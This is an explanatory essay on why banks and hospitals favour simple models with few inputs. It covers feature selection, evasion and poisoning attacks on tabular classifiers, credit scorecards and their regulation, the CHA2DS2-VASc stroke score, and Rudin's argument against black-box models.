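# Simple models with few inputs in lending, medicine and other high-stakes uses: why they are trusted and how they hold up under adversarial attack

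## Simple models, selected inputs and adversarial attacks

In lending, medicine and other fields where a wrong decision does serious harm, institutions often rely on statistical models. These are formulas, fitted to past cases, that predict an outcome for a person from facts about them. The facts, typically things like income, debt ratio or blood pressure, are the model's inputs, also called features or variables. Tabular data have one row per person and one named column per measured quantity. Many banks and hospitals prefer a simple model, one that a person can read in full, such as a points score, a short list of rules or a logistic regression with few inputs. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Modellers reduce the number of inputs by feature selection, which means choosing some of the available inputs and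 discarding the rest before or during training (fitting the model to past cases).

Deep networks, which are neural networks with several layers of calculation between input and output, can take in every available input. *Robusta* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paper on choosing inputs that withstand attack, nevertheless held that feature selection remains crucial in safety-critical settings, "where people tend to trust simpler models". This passing remark in the paper's introduction cites no source and does not specify whose trust is meant, but it expresses a common belief. People who hold it often also argue that a model with fewer inputs leaves an attacker less to manipulate.

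Trust is a vague word here, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes several things it might mean. It might mean confidence that a model predicts well, in which case an accuracy test is enough and readability adds nothing. It might mean feeling at ease with a model because one understands it. It might also mean willingness to hand over control because the model errs only where people would too, or confidence that the model will serve its real purpose when conditions differ from those in its training data. Resistance to attack falls under this last meaning, since an attacker changes the conditions on purpose.

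Wang and colleagues counted banking as safety-critical, alongside autonomous driving. Engineers usually reserve that term for systems whose failure injures or kills people, such as braking controllers or infusion pumps. An applicant can lose a house and a bank can lose money because of a wrong loan decision, but nobody is injured, so "high-stakes" describes lending better. Some medical uses are safety-critical, and others are only high-stakes.

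### Three meanings of "simple"

People call a model simple because it has few inputs, because its formula is simple, or because a person can read it. A model often has one of these properties without the others. On SpamBase, a collection of emails labelled as spam or legitimate, Wang and colleagues' selection method kept only four inputs, but the model that used them was a two-layer neural network. *LassoNet* (2019) selects inputs while training a neural network, so the finished model can have very few inputs and still have a complicated formula.

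Simple models with many inputs are just as common. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, described text-classification problems with about 15,000 words as inputs, even after the vocabulary was pruned. A logistic regression on such data has a one-line formula, but nobody can keep all its weights in mind. For this reason, Lipton argued that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

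Readability also has parts. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of models designed to be readable, still describes interpretability as an ill-defined concept and, drawing on Lipton, divides it into three properties:

- Simulatability: a person can inspect the whole model at once and work out its output for a given case.
- Decomposability: a person can analyse each input and each weight separately.
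- Algorithmic transparency: the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny.

A ten-item points score is simulatable, decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The regression with 15,000 words as inputs is decomposable, because each word has its own weight, but it is hardly simulatable, because a person can't readily work through that many inputs. Reading individual weights can also mislead, because each weight depends on which other inputs the modeller kept. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

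A sparse model gives most inputs a weight of zero, so by definition it uses few of them. Whether it is also simple depends on what is left once the unused inputs are removed.

### Selecting the inputs

Guyon and Elisseeff gave three aims for feature selection: better predictions, faster and cheaper models, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. They did not list security as an aim. Feature selection methods fall into three families.

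Filter methods score the inputs before anyone trains the final model. A bank with 200 fields on its application form might compute the correlation of each field with default and keep the ten highest. This is quick, but a filter that scores inputs one at a time can discard a useful combination. Guyon and Elisseeff constructed a case in which the outcome depends on whether two inputs match, and the inputs separate the classes well together even though each is useless alone.

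Wrapper methods train the model on different subsets of inputs and compare the results. In forward selection, the bank starts with no inputs, tries each one in turn, adds the one that improves predictions most, and repeats. Backward elimination starts with all the inputs and drops the least useful one in each round. Both methods try only a fraction of the possible subsets, which is necessary because even thirty inputs allow more than a billion.

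Embedded methods select inputs in the course of training. The standard example is LASSO, which Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, wrote as a search for the weights w that minimise

C(w) + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where C(w) is the model's error on the training data and λ sets the price of large weights. As λ rises, more weights fall to exactly zero and their inputs drop out. Ridge, the usual alternative, penalises the squares of the weights. A squared penalty almost vanishes as a weight nears zero, so ridge shrinks all the weights and generally keeps every input in the model, whereas the LASSO penalty costs the same for the last bit of weight as for the first.

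None of these methods guarantees that the final model will be simple. Guyon and Elisseeff thought it reasonable to select inputs with a linear model and then train a more complex, non-linear model on the selected inputs.

### Evasion, poisoning and the attacker's knowledge

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model makes a wrong decision. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a spammer who writes "che@p" for "cheap". Lipton described a legal equivalent in credit scoring, in which a borrower improves their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount, without becoming any more able to repay.

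In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model trained on it is wrong from the start. For example, a dishonest loan broker might arrange for a series of applicants to list the same fictitious employer, take out small loans and repay them promptly. When the bank retrains its model on data that includes these loans, listing that employer counts in an applicant's favour.

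Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one where the attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to submit queries. A former employee who kept a copy of the bank's scorecard can mount a white-box attack. A broker who submits trial applications and notes which ones pass is mounting a black-box attack, and may use the results to build a substitute model and attack that instead. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, as when someone knows which inputs the bank uses but not their weights. NIST acknowledges that the white-box assumption is very strong, but researchers make it to learn how a system holds up against the worst possible adversary.

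The attack surface is the set of inputs an attacker can change, with each weighted by how easy it is to change and how much it affects the decision. A loan applicant can easily move money between accounts before applying, but would find it much harder to alter a court record of bankruptcy.

### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could change inputs without limit would defeat any model, so a security claim has to state a limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) does this by assigning each case a set of allowed perturbations (changes to its inputs). The limit is called the perturbation budget, and researchers usually express it with a norm, which measures the size of a change.

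Suppose an applicant overstates monthly income by $400 and understates monthly debt payments by $300. The four common norms measure this one lie differently:

| Norm | What it measures | This applicant | A budget of this kind in lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of inputs altered | 2 | The applicant can forge at most two documents |
| L1 | Sum of the changes | $700 | The applicant can disguise $700 in total, split in any way |
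| L2 | Straight-line length of the change | $500 | The altered application must stay within $500, in straight-line distance, of the true one |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | $400 | The bank overlooks errors of up to $400 in any one entry |

Income and debt payments are both in dollars, so the arithmetic is easy. When inputs have different units, such as age and number of accounts, researchers first put them on a common scale.

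Norms came into this field from work on images, where a small enough change is invisible. The review *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) explains that they suit loan data less well, because a numerically tiny change may still break a rule that any loan officer knows. Changes of the same size can also differ in how much attention they attract. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) contrasts an applicant who alters a salary, which a bank will look at, with one who alters the number of pets. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) keeps the L2 norm as the most established measure but adds that altered cases must respect the relations between inputs, and that human checks can stop an attack that looks odd. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), a study of peer-to-peer loans, restricts which inputs its attacks may change but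 still calls them stylised approximations.

### How gradient attacks find a direction

Within a budget, the attacker must choose which inputs to change and in which direction. In a gradient attack, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss to choose. The loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse, and the gradient lists, for each input, how steeply the loss rises when that input increases slightly.

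Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

altered input = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Here x is the original case and ε is the L-infinity budget. Every input moves by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

For example, a logistic regression for loans might have three inputs on a common scale, with weights towards approval of 0.8 for income, −1.2 for debt ratio and −0.5 for late payments. Suppose the model correctly rejects an applicant, and an attacker can change each input by at most ε = 0.1. FGSM raises income by 0.1 and lowers the other two inputs by 0.1 each, which increases the score by 0.1 × (0.8 + 1.2 + 0.5) = 0.25. The applicant gets the loan if this increase exceeds the margin, the distance between the original score and the approval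 threshold. The attack therefore succeeds if the margin is 0.2 but not if it is 0.3.

For logistic regression the method is exact, meaning that no other change within the same L-infinity limit does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. Letting each pixel change by a quarter of its range raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The model's simple formula did not protect it, because it had a great many inputs and small changes to each of them added up.

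In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so one large step may miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. After each step the attacker recomputes the gradient and, if the altered case is outside the budget, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Attackers usually repeat the whole procedure from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of five images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. Their evidence comes from images and does not prove the conjecture, but *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark attack.

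Defenders use the same procedure in adversarial training. The modeller attacks the training examples and fits the model to the altered versions, so that it learns to resist such attacks. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a min-max problem, in which the modeller seeks the weights that minimise the loss after the attacker has maximised it within the budget.

Two standard measures of performance under attack are robust accuracy, the share of all cases the model still gets right, and the attack success rate, the share of its correct decisions that the attack flips. If a model is right about 900 of 1,000 applicants and an attack flips 300 of those 900 decisions, its robust accuracy is 60% and the attack success rate is 33%. The two measures can rank models differently because the success rate leaves out cases the model got wrong before the attack. For accuracy without an attacker, researchers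 in lending and medicine often report the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the case for simple models, as a matter of both trust and security, runs as follows.

Premise 1: A person can inspect a model that has few inputs.

Premise 2: Cutting a model down to few inputs costs little accuracy.

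Premise 3: Fewer inputs leave an attacker less to manipulate.

Premise 4: A model that leaves an attacker less to manipulate is harder to attack.

Conclusion: Where the stakes are high, a model with few inputs deserves more trust than a model with many.

Premise 1 assumes that models with few inputs are readable, but the four-input neural network shows that they may not be. Premise 2 is an empirical claim that may hold for one dataset and not another. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition if the attack surface is just the number of inputs. But the attack surface also depends on how hard each input is to manipulate and how much it changes the model's output. If a bank drops a verified bankruptcy record and keeps self-reported income, its model has fewer inputs but is quite possibly easier to cheat.

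Researchers openly disagree about premise 4. Bao and colleagues argued that removing unimportant inputs stops an attacker from using them and forces larger distortions of the rest. Zhang and colleagues warned that feature selection may make evasion easier, because the attacker then needs to alter fewer inputs. Much of the disagreement comes from how the attacker's changes are measured. Suppose an attacker must change 8 inputs out of 100 to fool a full model and 3 out of 10 to fool a reduced one. The reduced model is easier to fool if we count forged documents, but harder if we measure the share of the application that must change, which is 30% against 8%. Bao and colleagues considered comparisons by total change unfair for this reason. The count matters to an applicant who pays a forger by the document, while the share matters more to a bank that screens for applications that look strange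 as a whole.

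## Why banks and hospitals choose models with few inputs

Lenders and doctors adopted points scores for practical reasons, decades before researchers began attacking statistical models. A lender has to tell applicants why it refused them and satisfy its supervisor that its model works. A doctor needs an answer at the bedside, often without a full set of test results. These needs make models with few inputs attractive but rarely necessary, and some figures on the models banks and hospitals use suggest a preference for more inputs.

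### How a lender builds a scorecard

A credit scorecard assigns points to each answer on the application or entry in the credit record, and the total decides or helps to decide whether the bank lends. The literature review in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* lists interpretability, stability and regulatory familiarity as the strengths of scorecards and logistic regression.

The modeller starts from past loans and labels each one good or bad, where bad might mean that the borrower fell 90 days behind. The next step is to cut each candidate input into bands. Suppose a bank has 10,000 old loans, 9,000 good and 1,000 bad, and is considering the number of late payments in the two years before the application:

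| Late payments | Good loans | Bad loans | Share of all good | Share of all bad | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,750 | 500 | 75% | 50% | 0.41 | 39 |
| One | 1,350 | 250 | 15% | 25% | −0.51 | 18 |
| Two or more | 900 | 250 | 10% | 25% | −0.92 | 9 |

The weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of the share of all good loans that fall in the band divided by the share of all bad loans that do. It is positive where good borrowers are over-represented. To decide whether to keep the input, the modeller multiplies each band's weight of evidence by the gap between the two shares and adds up the results. The sum, called the information value, is 0.29 here. By a common rule of thumb, an input below 0.02 is useless and one between 0.1 and 0.3 is moderately useful, so the modeller keeps late payments. This is a filter method of feature selection, and it removes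 most of the fields a bank could have used, leaving around a dozen on a typical card.

The modeller then fits a logistic regression, using the weight of evidence of each answer's band as the input. Suppose the coefficient for late payments is 0.8. The next step is to convert the result into whole points. If the bank wants every 20 points to double the odds of repayment, one unit on the regression's scale equals 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.9 points. A clean record then adds 0.8 × 0.41 × 28.9, or about 9 points, while one late payment subtracts 12 and two or more subtract 21. Adding 30 to every band removes the negative numbers and gives the last column of the table.

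Sorting each input into bands makes the scorecard easy to use and handles missing data well, because "no answer" can be its own band. But it also means the score jumps when an input moves into a different band and doesn't change when the input moves within one. An applicant who hides a single late payment gains 21 points, enough to double the apparent odds of repayment.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

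In the United States, an applicant who is refused credit has a right to an explanation. Congress added this right to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, hoping it would help applicants find errors in their records and make it harder for lenders to discriminate. Under Regulation B, which sets out the Act's detailed rules, the lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It is not enough to say only that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or reach the qualifying score.

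A scorecard makes it easy to give reasons for a refusal. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a bank may find them by comparing the applicant's score on each input with the average for people who only just passed. For example, on a card with four inputs and a pass mark of 110, a refused applicant might score 9 for late payments, 20 for use of card limits, 22 for time in the job and 30 for length of credit history, for a total of 81. If applicants who barely passed averaged 33, 28, 25 and 24, the refused applicant fell short by 24 points on late payments and 8 on card limits, so the bank gives those as the main reasons. A clerk can work this out by hand from the same scores that led to the refusal.

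However, the rule doesn't limit the number of inputs a model can use. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, but that applies to the letter, not the model. A lender can use a far more complicated model and still comply if it can work out which inputs counted most against the applicant.

The usual tool for this is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of default with no information about an applicant, 8% given only the income, 16% given only the debts, and 12% given both. Adding the debts first raises the predicted risk by 6 points, and adding them after the income raises it by 4. The Shapley value of the debts is the average, 5 points. The value for income is −3 points, and the two together account for the whole rise from 10% to 12%. With thirty inputs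 there are more than a billion combinations to consider, so software has to approximate the values or exploit the structure of the model. Such explanations may not be accurate enough to rely on, but their existence weakens the claim that the duty to give reasons forces lenders to keep their models simple.

Lenders also have to defend each input. Regulation B forbids them to score applicants on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or marital status. They may score age only in a statistically validated system that does not mark down applicants aged 62 or over for their age. An input that looks harmless may still be a proxy for a forbidden one, as a postcode can be for race. Defending two hundred inputs is much harder than defending twelve, and a combination of inputs can act as a proxy even when no single input does.

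European law also gives people a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. Publishing even a simple model may therefore fail to explain a decision, because a refused customer may learn nothing from reading the one-line formula of a logistic regression.

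### Supervisors and the cost of complexity

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the existing guidance on model risk for banks with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Accounts of why American banks avoid complicated models often cite the earlier guidance, SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011.

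Model risk here means the chance of financial harm from decisions that rely on a model's output. The agencies distinguish a model's inherent risk from its materiality. Inherent risk depends on the model's assumptions, complexity and input quality, and the agencies state that it "increases with model complexity". Materiality depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. A simple scorecard that decides every mortgage application is therefore highly material and still needs close oversight.

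In practice, simple models cost a bank less to validate. The agencies expect the rigour of testing to match a model's complexity and materiality, and they want independent experts with enough standing in the bank to challenge the people who built it. Those experts can rebuild a scorecard from the development data and question each band, but they have much more work to do on a deep network. The agencies do not rule out deep networks or other models that nobody can read in full. Where it is impractical to evaluate the theory behind a model, they suggest measuring its interpretability or comparing it with other models.

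The guidance also constrains banks only weakly. The agencies describe it as unenforceable and do not criticise banks merely for departing from it, although they can still act against breaches of the law and unsafe practices. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI (systems that produce text or images) or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), but it does cover a deep network that scores loans. It does not count simple arithmetic, or fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them, as "models". It therefore excludes a rule list that a loan officer wrote from experience, but probably covers a list that software learned from data, even if that list is shorter.

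On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models. In the bulletin that announced both changes, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also promised a request for information on how banks use AI, so supervisory expectations may change again.

The agencies discuss bad data, wrong assumptions, changing markets and banks that use a model for something it was not built to do, but they barely mention attackers. Their advice on development, validation and monitoring does not cover applicants who falsify an input, so a bank could follow all of it without checking which of its model's twelve inputs a borrower can forge.

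A bank may also be unable to inspect the simple formula it uses. Many lenders buy their scores from outside firms, and the agencies acknowledge that the vendor may withhold the code, the data or the method. The bank then sees only a number and perhaps some reason codes, even if the model is short enough to read in a minute.

Peer-to-peer platforms, which match borrowers with individual investors online, are more lightly supervised than banks. According to the review in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, they also use a wider range of data and models than banks, which are conservatively regulated and rely on standardised scoring. The comparison is loose, because the platforms also serve borrowers with little credit history and have more need of unusual data. But it suggests that part of banks' preference for simple models comes from regulation and habit, and would weaken if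 the regulation changed.

### A stroke score at the bedside

Medicine arrived at similar models without a duty to explain refusals. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that lets blood pool in the heart and form clots, and a clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. Anticoagulant drugs reduce the danger but make bleeding more likely, so doctors want to know which patients have enough to gain. The cardiologist Gregory Lip and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2010, CHA2DS2-VASc, whose name lists its items:

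| Letter | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| C | Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| H | Hypertension (high blood pressure) | 1 |
| A2 | Age 75 or over | 2 |
| D | Diabetes | 1 |
| S2 | Earlier stroke, mini-stroke or travelling clot | 2 |
| V | Vascular disease, such as an earlier heart attack | 1 |
| A | Age 65 to 74 | 1 |
| Sc | Sex category: female | 1 |

The score has eight items but only seven inputs, because age appears twice, and the highest possible total is 9. A 72-year-old woman with high blood pressure and diabetes scores one point for her age, one for her sex and one for each condition, for a total of 4. American guidelines from 2023 recommend anticoagulants for men who score 2 or more and women who score 3 or more, so her doctor would normally prescribe them.

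Anyone can do this sum in their head, and the name is a reminder of what to ask. This simplicity makes the score somewhat less precise, because every weight is either 1 or 2. Heart failure and diabetes count the same, although there is no reason to think they raise the risk by exactly the same amount. Hand calculation matters less than it once did, because a hospital with electronic records could run a model with hundreds of inputs in the background and show the doctor only the result.

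Missing data is a more durable reason to use few inputs. A doctor can fill in the whole score from a conversation and the patient's medical history, without waiting for a blood test or a scan. If a model has two hundred inputs, some patients will lack many of them, and somebody must decide how to fill the gaps. Hospitals also differ in which tests they order and how they record them, so a model that relies on these details is more likely to fail at another hospital than one that uses seven facts every clinic collects.

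Having few inputs also makes a score easy for others to check. In 2011 Jonas Olesen and colleagues tested CHA2DS2-VASc on 73,538 patients in Danish national registers who had atrial fibrillation and were not taking anticoagulants. They needed only the list of inputs, not software from the score's developers. Among patients who scored zero, about 0.8 in every 100 had a stroke or similar event per year. The rate was about 1.7 per 100 among those who scored zero on CHADS2, an older score with five inputs. The patients were new, but the team was not wholly independent because it included Gregory Lip, who had helped develop CHA2DS2-VASc. Researchers elsewhere have since repeated the test on their own registers, which is much harder to do with a model whose owner keeps it secret.

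The comparison with CHADS2 also shows that cardiologists chose inputs for their usefulness in the clinic, rather than to keep the number as small as possible. They went from five inputs to seven because the extra ones helped to find patients who could safely go without treatment. In 2024 the European Society of Cardiology recommended a version without the item for sex, partly because that item complicated practice. The 72-year-old woman would score 3 on this version, above the threshold of 2 for recommending treatment, and would get the same prescription.

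None of this involves an attacker. A patient has little to gain from inventing a stroke to obtain a blood thinner, and the people who designed and tested the score were concerned with honest but possibly incomplete records. Other medical scores control access to something scarce or valuable, which gives people a motive to cheat.

### What banks and hospitals actually use

Financial firms also use complex models. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model by a wide margin, with 32% of all reported uses. This method builds a small decision tree, then a second tree that corrects the errors of the first, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds. The prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs. With so many trees, no one can read a boosted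 model in full, even if it uses only ten inputs.

Transformers, the type of deep network behind chatbots, came second with 10%, followed by random forests and decision trees. Linear models, which include logistic regression, appeared only among the "other notable examples".

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem against the claim that finance prefers simple models. The survey covered every business area, and operations and IT accounted for about 22% of uses, compared with 11% for retail banking. Firms rated 62% of their uses as having low materiality. The survey also defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, so a bank that has run the same logistic scorecard since 1998 may well have left it out. The figures show that simple models are a minority among the newer models firms have added, but not what share of loan decisions still depends on a scorecard.

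Firms do want some explanation of their models. In the same survey, 81% of those using AI applied some method of explanation, and 64% used Shapley values. This fits the legal duties described above. However, the firms choose a model for its predictions and explain it afterwards, rather than choosing a model that a person can read. Even so, 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% reported a complete one. The Bank attributed much of this incomplete understanding to models bought from other firms.

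The market has since moved further from scorecards. In the next survey in the series, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, up from 75% two years earlier, although Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) warns that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose networks on which most generative AI runs, accounted for 17% of uses. Much of this growth has little to do with lending decisions. Most of the AI agents that firms had deployed only supported human decisions, and fewer than 10% of respondents let agents approve customer outcomes or planned to.

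Credit risk modelling is nonetheless a common use of AI. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 54% reported using AI for it, making it one of the leading uses in risk and compliance, just behind fraud detection at 58%.

Bankers also seem willing to give up readability for better performance. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, conducted by the research firm FT Longitude with SAS and Microsoft. In it, 63% said they would accept a black-box model, one whose workings they could barely see, if it performed better than an explainable one. SAS and Microsoft both sell AI to banks, and accepting a black box in a survey is easier than getting one past a validation team. Still, a majority that large is hard to reconcile with a general preference for simple models. It suggests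 that bankers prefer whichever model performs best among those they can get approved.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of authorised AI-enabled devices is the closest thing to a census of AI in medicine. By mid-2025 it held more than 1,200 devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The FDA sorts the list by medical specialty, not by type of model, so nobody can count deep networks from it directly. But deep networks have been the standard method for reading medical images since the mid-2010s, because the inputs of an image such as a chest X-ray are its pixels. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so no doctor could pick the ten most important ones and write a points score for them.

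The FDA's list is a poor guide to how many simple models hospitals use, because most of them never appear on it. A score printed on a card is not a device, so it is not listed. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also exempts some software that advises clinicians, if it meets several conditions. Two of these are that the software must not analyse medical images, which rules out deep networks that read scans, and that the clinician must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. A program that adds up CHA2DS2-VASc and displays the items has a good chance of qualifying. The exemption keeps such programs off the list and gives software makers a strong commercial reason to keep their models readable. Hospitals can rely on deep networks for images and points scores for treatment decisions without inconsistency, since the two kinds of model do different jobs.

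### Attackers in the European AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the main exception to the general lack of discussion of attackers. It classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless the AI is used to detect financial fraud. The preamble gives social reasons for this, namely that a credit score can decide whether someone gets a loan, a home, electricity or a phone line, and that a model trained on past decisions can repeat past discrimination. High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, documentation, transparency and human oversight, all of which are probably cheaper to meet with a model that people can read.

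Article 15 adds requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A high-risk system must hold up as well as possible against errors and faults, and it must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The article then names particular attacks. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

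- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which is tampering with ready-made components that the provider builds into the system;
- evasion attacks, which the Act also calls adversarial examples;
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself.

European law therefore covers both evasion and poisoning. But Article 15 does not recommend any type of model or mention the number of inputs. A provider could try to comply by removing forgeable inputs, using adversarial training or checking applicants' documents more carefully. It is also unclear how far the article applies to lending. An applicant who overstates their income is using the application form as the bank intended, and may not count as an unauthorised third party. The provision on evasion fits this case better, though a false salary may deceive the bank without exploiting any weakness in the model.

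None of this binds lenders yet. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force that July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Creditworthiness systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. High-risk AI in regulated products, including many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

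*Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services*, published by Cambridge Network, reports that adversarial threats to AI were a priority for 50% of financial firms and 57% of regulators in the Cambridge survey, but for only 35% of the companies that sell AI to them. Legal 500 reports that in the UK survey of 2026, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, and 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for such systems. The two surveys cover different firms, so the vendors in one are not necessarily the suppliers in the other, but a bank that relies on its supplier to have thought about attackers may be relying on the party least likely to have done so.

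## Whether simple models are as accurate and as easy to check as claimed

The first two premises of the case for simple models are that a person can inspect a model with few inputs, and that cutting a model down to few inputs reduces its accuracy only slightly. Neither premise involves attackers, and researchers have tested both on ordinary data. However, most of the accuracy studies compare a simple formula with a complicated one using the same inputs. They show how much accuracy a bank loses by choosing logistic regression over boosted trees, but give only indirect evidence of how much it loses by going from two hundred inputs to twelve.

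### Rudin's argument against black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for simple models in high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objected to the common practice of making a decision with a black box and explaining it with a second, simpler model. If the second model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and a person who receives one can't tell whether theirs is wrong. She wanted institutions to use interpretable models from the start, and suggested a rule forbidding black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

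Rudin called it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, at least for data in which each input has a natural meaning. She wrote that on such data, deep networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or short rule lists once the inputs are well prepared.

Her explanation starts from the fact that many different models usually fit a finite set of past cases about equally well. She used the name "Rashomon set" for all models whose accuracy is within a chosen tolerance of the best one, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and its models make varied predictions, some of them are probably close to a simpler function that also belongs to the set.

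Lending data illustrate why a Rashomon set, the group of models that predict about equally well on the same data, might be large. Borrowers who pay late also tend to have high credit card balances and short credit histories. A model can rely on any of these inputs and rank applicants in much the same order, so the modeller may be able to choose a version with five inputs over one with fifty. Rudin offered the argument as a theory, and her evidence that Rashomon sets are often large was that very different algorithms tend to perform alike on the same data.

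One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS requires more than 130 factors. CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of rules, produced a substitute with three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, the rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

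This is weaker evidence than it looks, because COMPAS is a poor stand-in for the best available black box. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin noted that it would be readable if its owner published it. A 2018 competition gave a better test. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted a readable model instead and won one of the prizes. She reported that the readable and black-box models performed equally well on FICO's data.

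Rudin had never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but she accepted that such a problem might exist. She and David Carlson were more sceptical in their tutorial *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), where they doubted that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

Rudin conceded that even if a good simple model exists, finding it is computationally hard and takes knowledge of the field, and that many organisations employ nobody who can do it. She thought the effort worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences. Someone must also decide how much less accurate than the best model a simple one may be. A bank that accepts a model one percentage point less accurate than the best makes 10,000 more wrong decisions on a million applications, and the theory provides no way to decide whether that is too many.

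Rudin defended interpretable models, a wider class than models with few inputs. She regarded sparsity as a useful measure of interpretability for tabular data because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. But the FICO winner was an additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. Such a model can be readable one curve at a time, even with dozens of inputs.

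### Logistic regression and machine learning in medicine

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covers 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that used both logistic regression and machine learning to predict a yes-or-no outcome for patients. The reviewers counted decision trees, random forests and neural networks as machine learning, and LASSO and ridge as logistic regression. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs.

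The reviewers judged 145 of the studies' 282 AUC comparisons to be at low risk of bias, and in these the average difference was zero. In the other 137, machine learning did better on average, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. The most common problem was a faulty or unclear test procedure. For example, a researcher might tune a model's settings on all the patients, including those set aside for the test. This inflates the results of flexible models most, because they have more settings to tune.

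The review supports Rudin, but its confidence interval around zero is wide enough to allow either side a modest advantage, about 0.03 at an AUC of 0.75. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer, so the results are weak evidence about deep networks. 79% of the studies did not address calibration, which is whether, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the event. A doctor who treats everyone above a fixed level of risk needs a model that is well calibrated as well as good at ranking patients.

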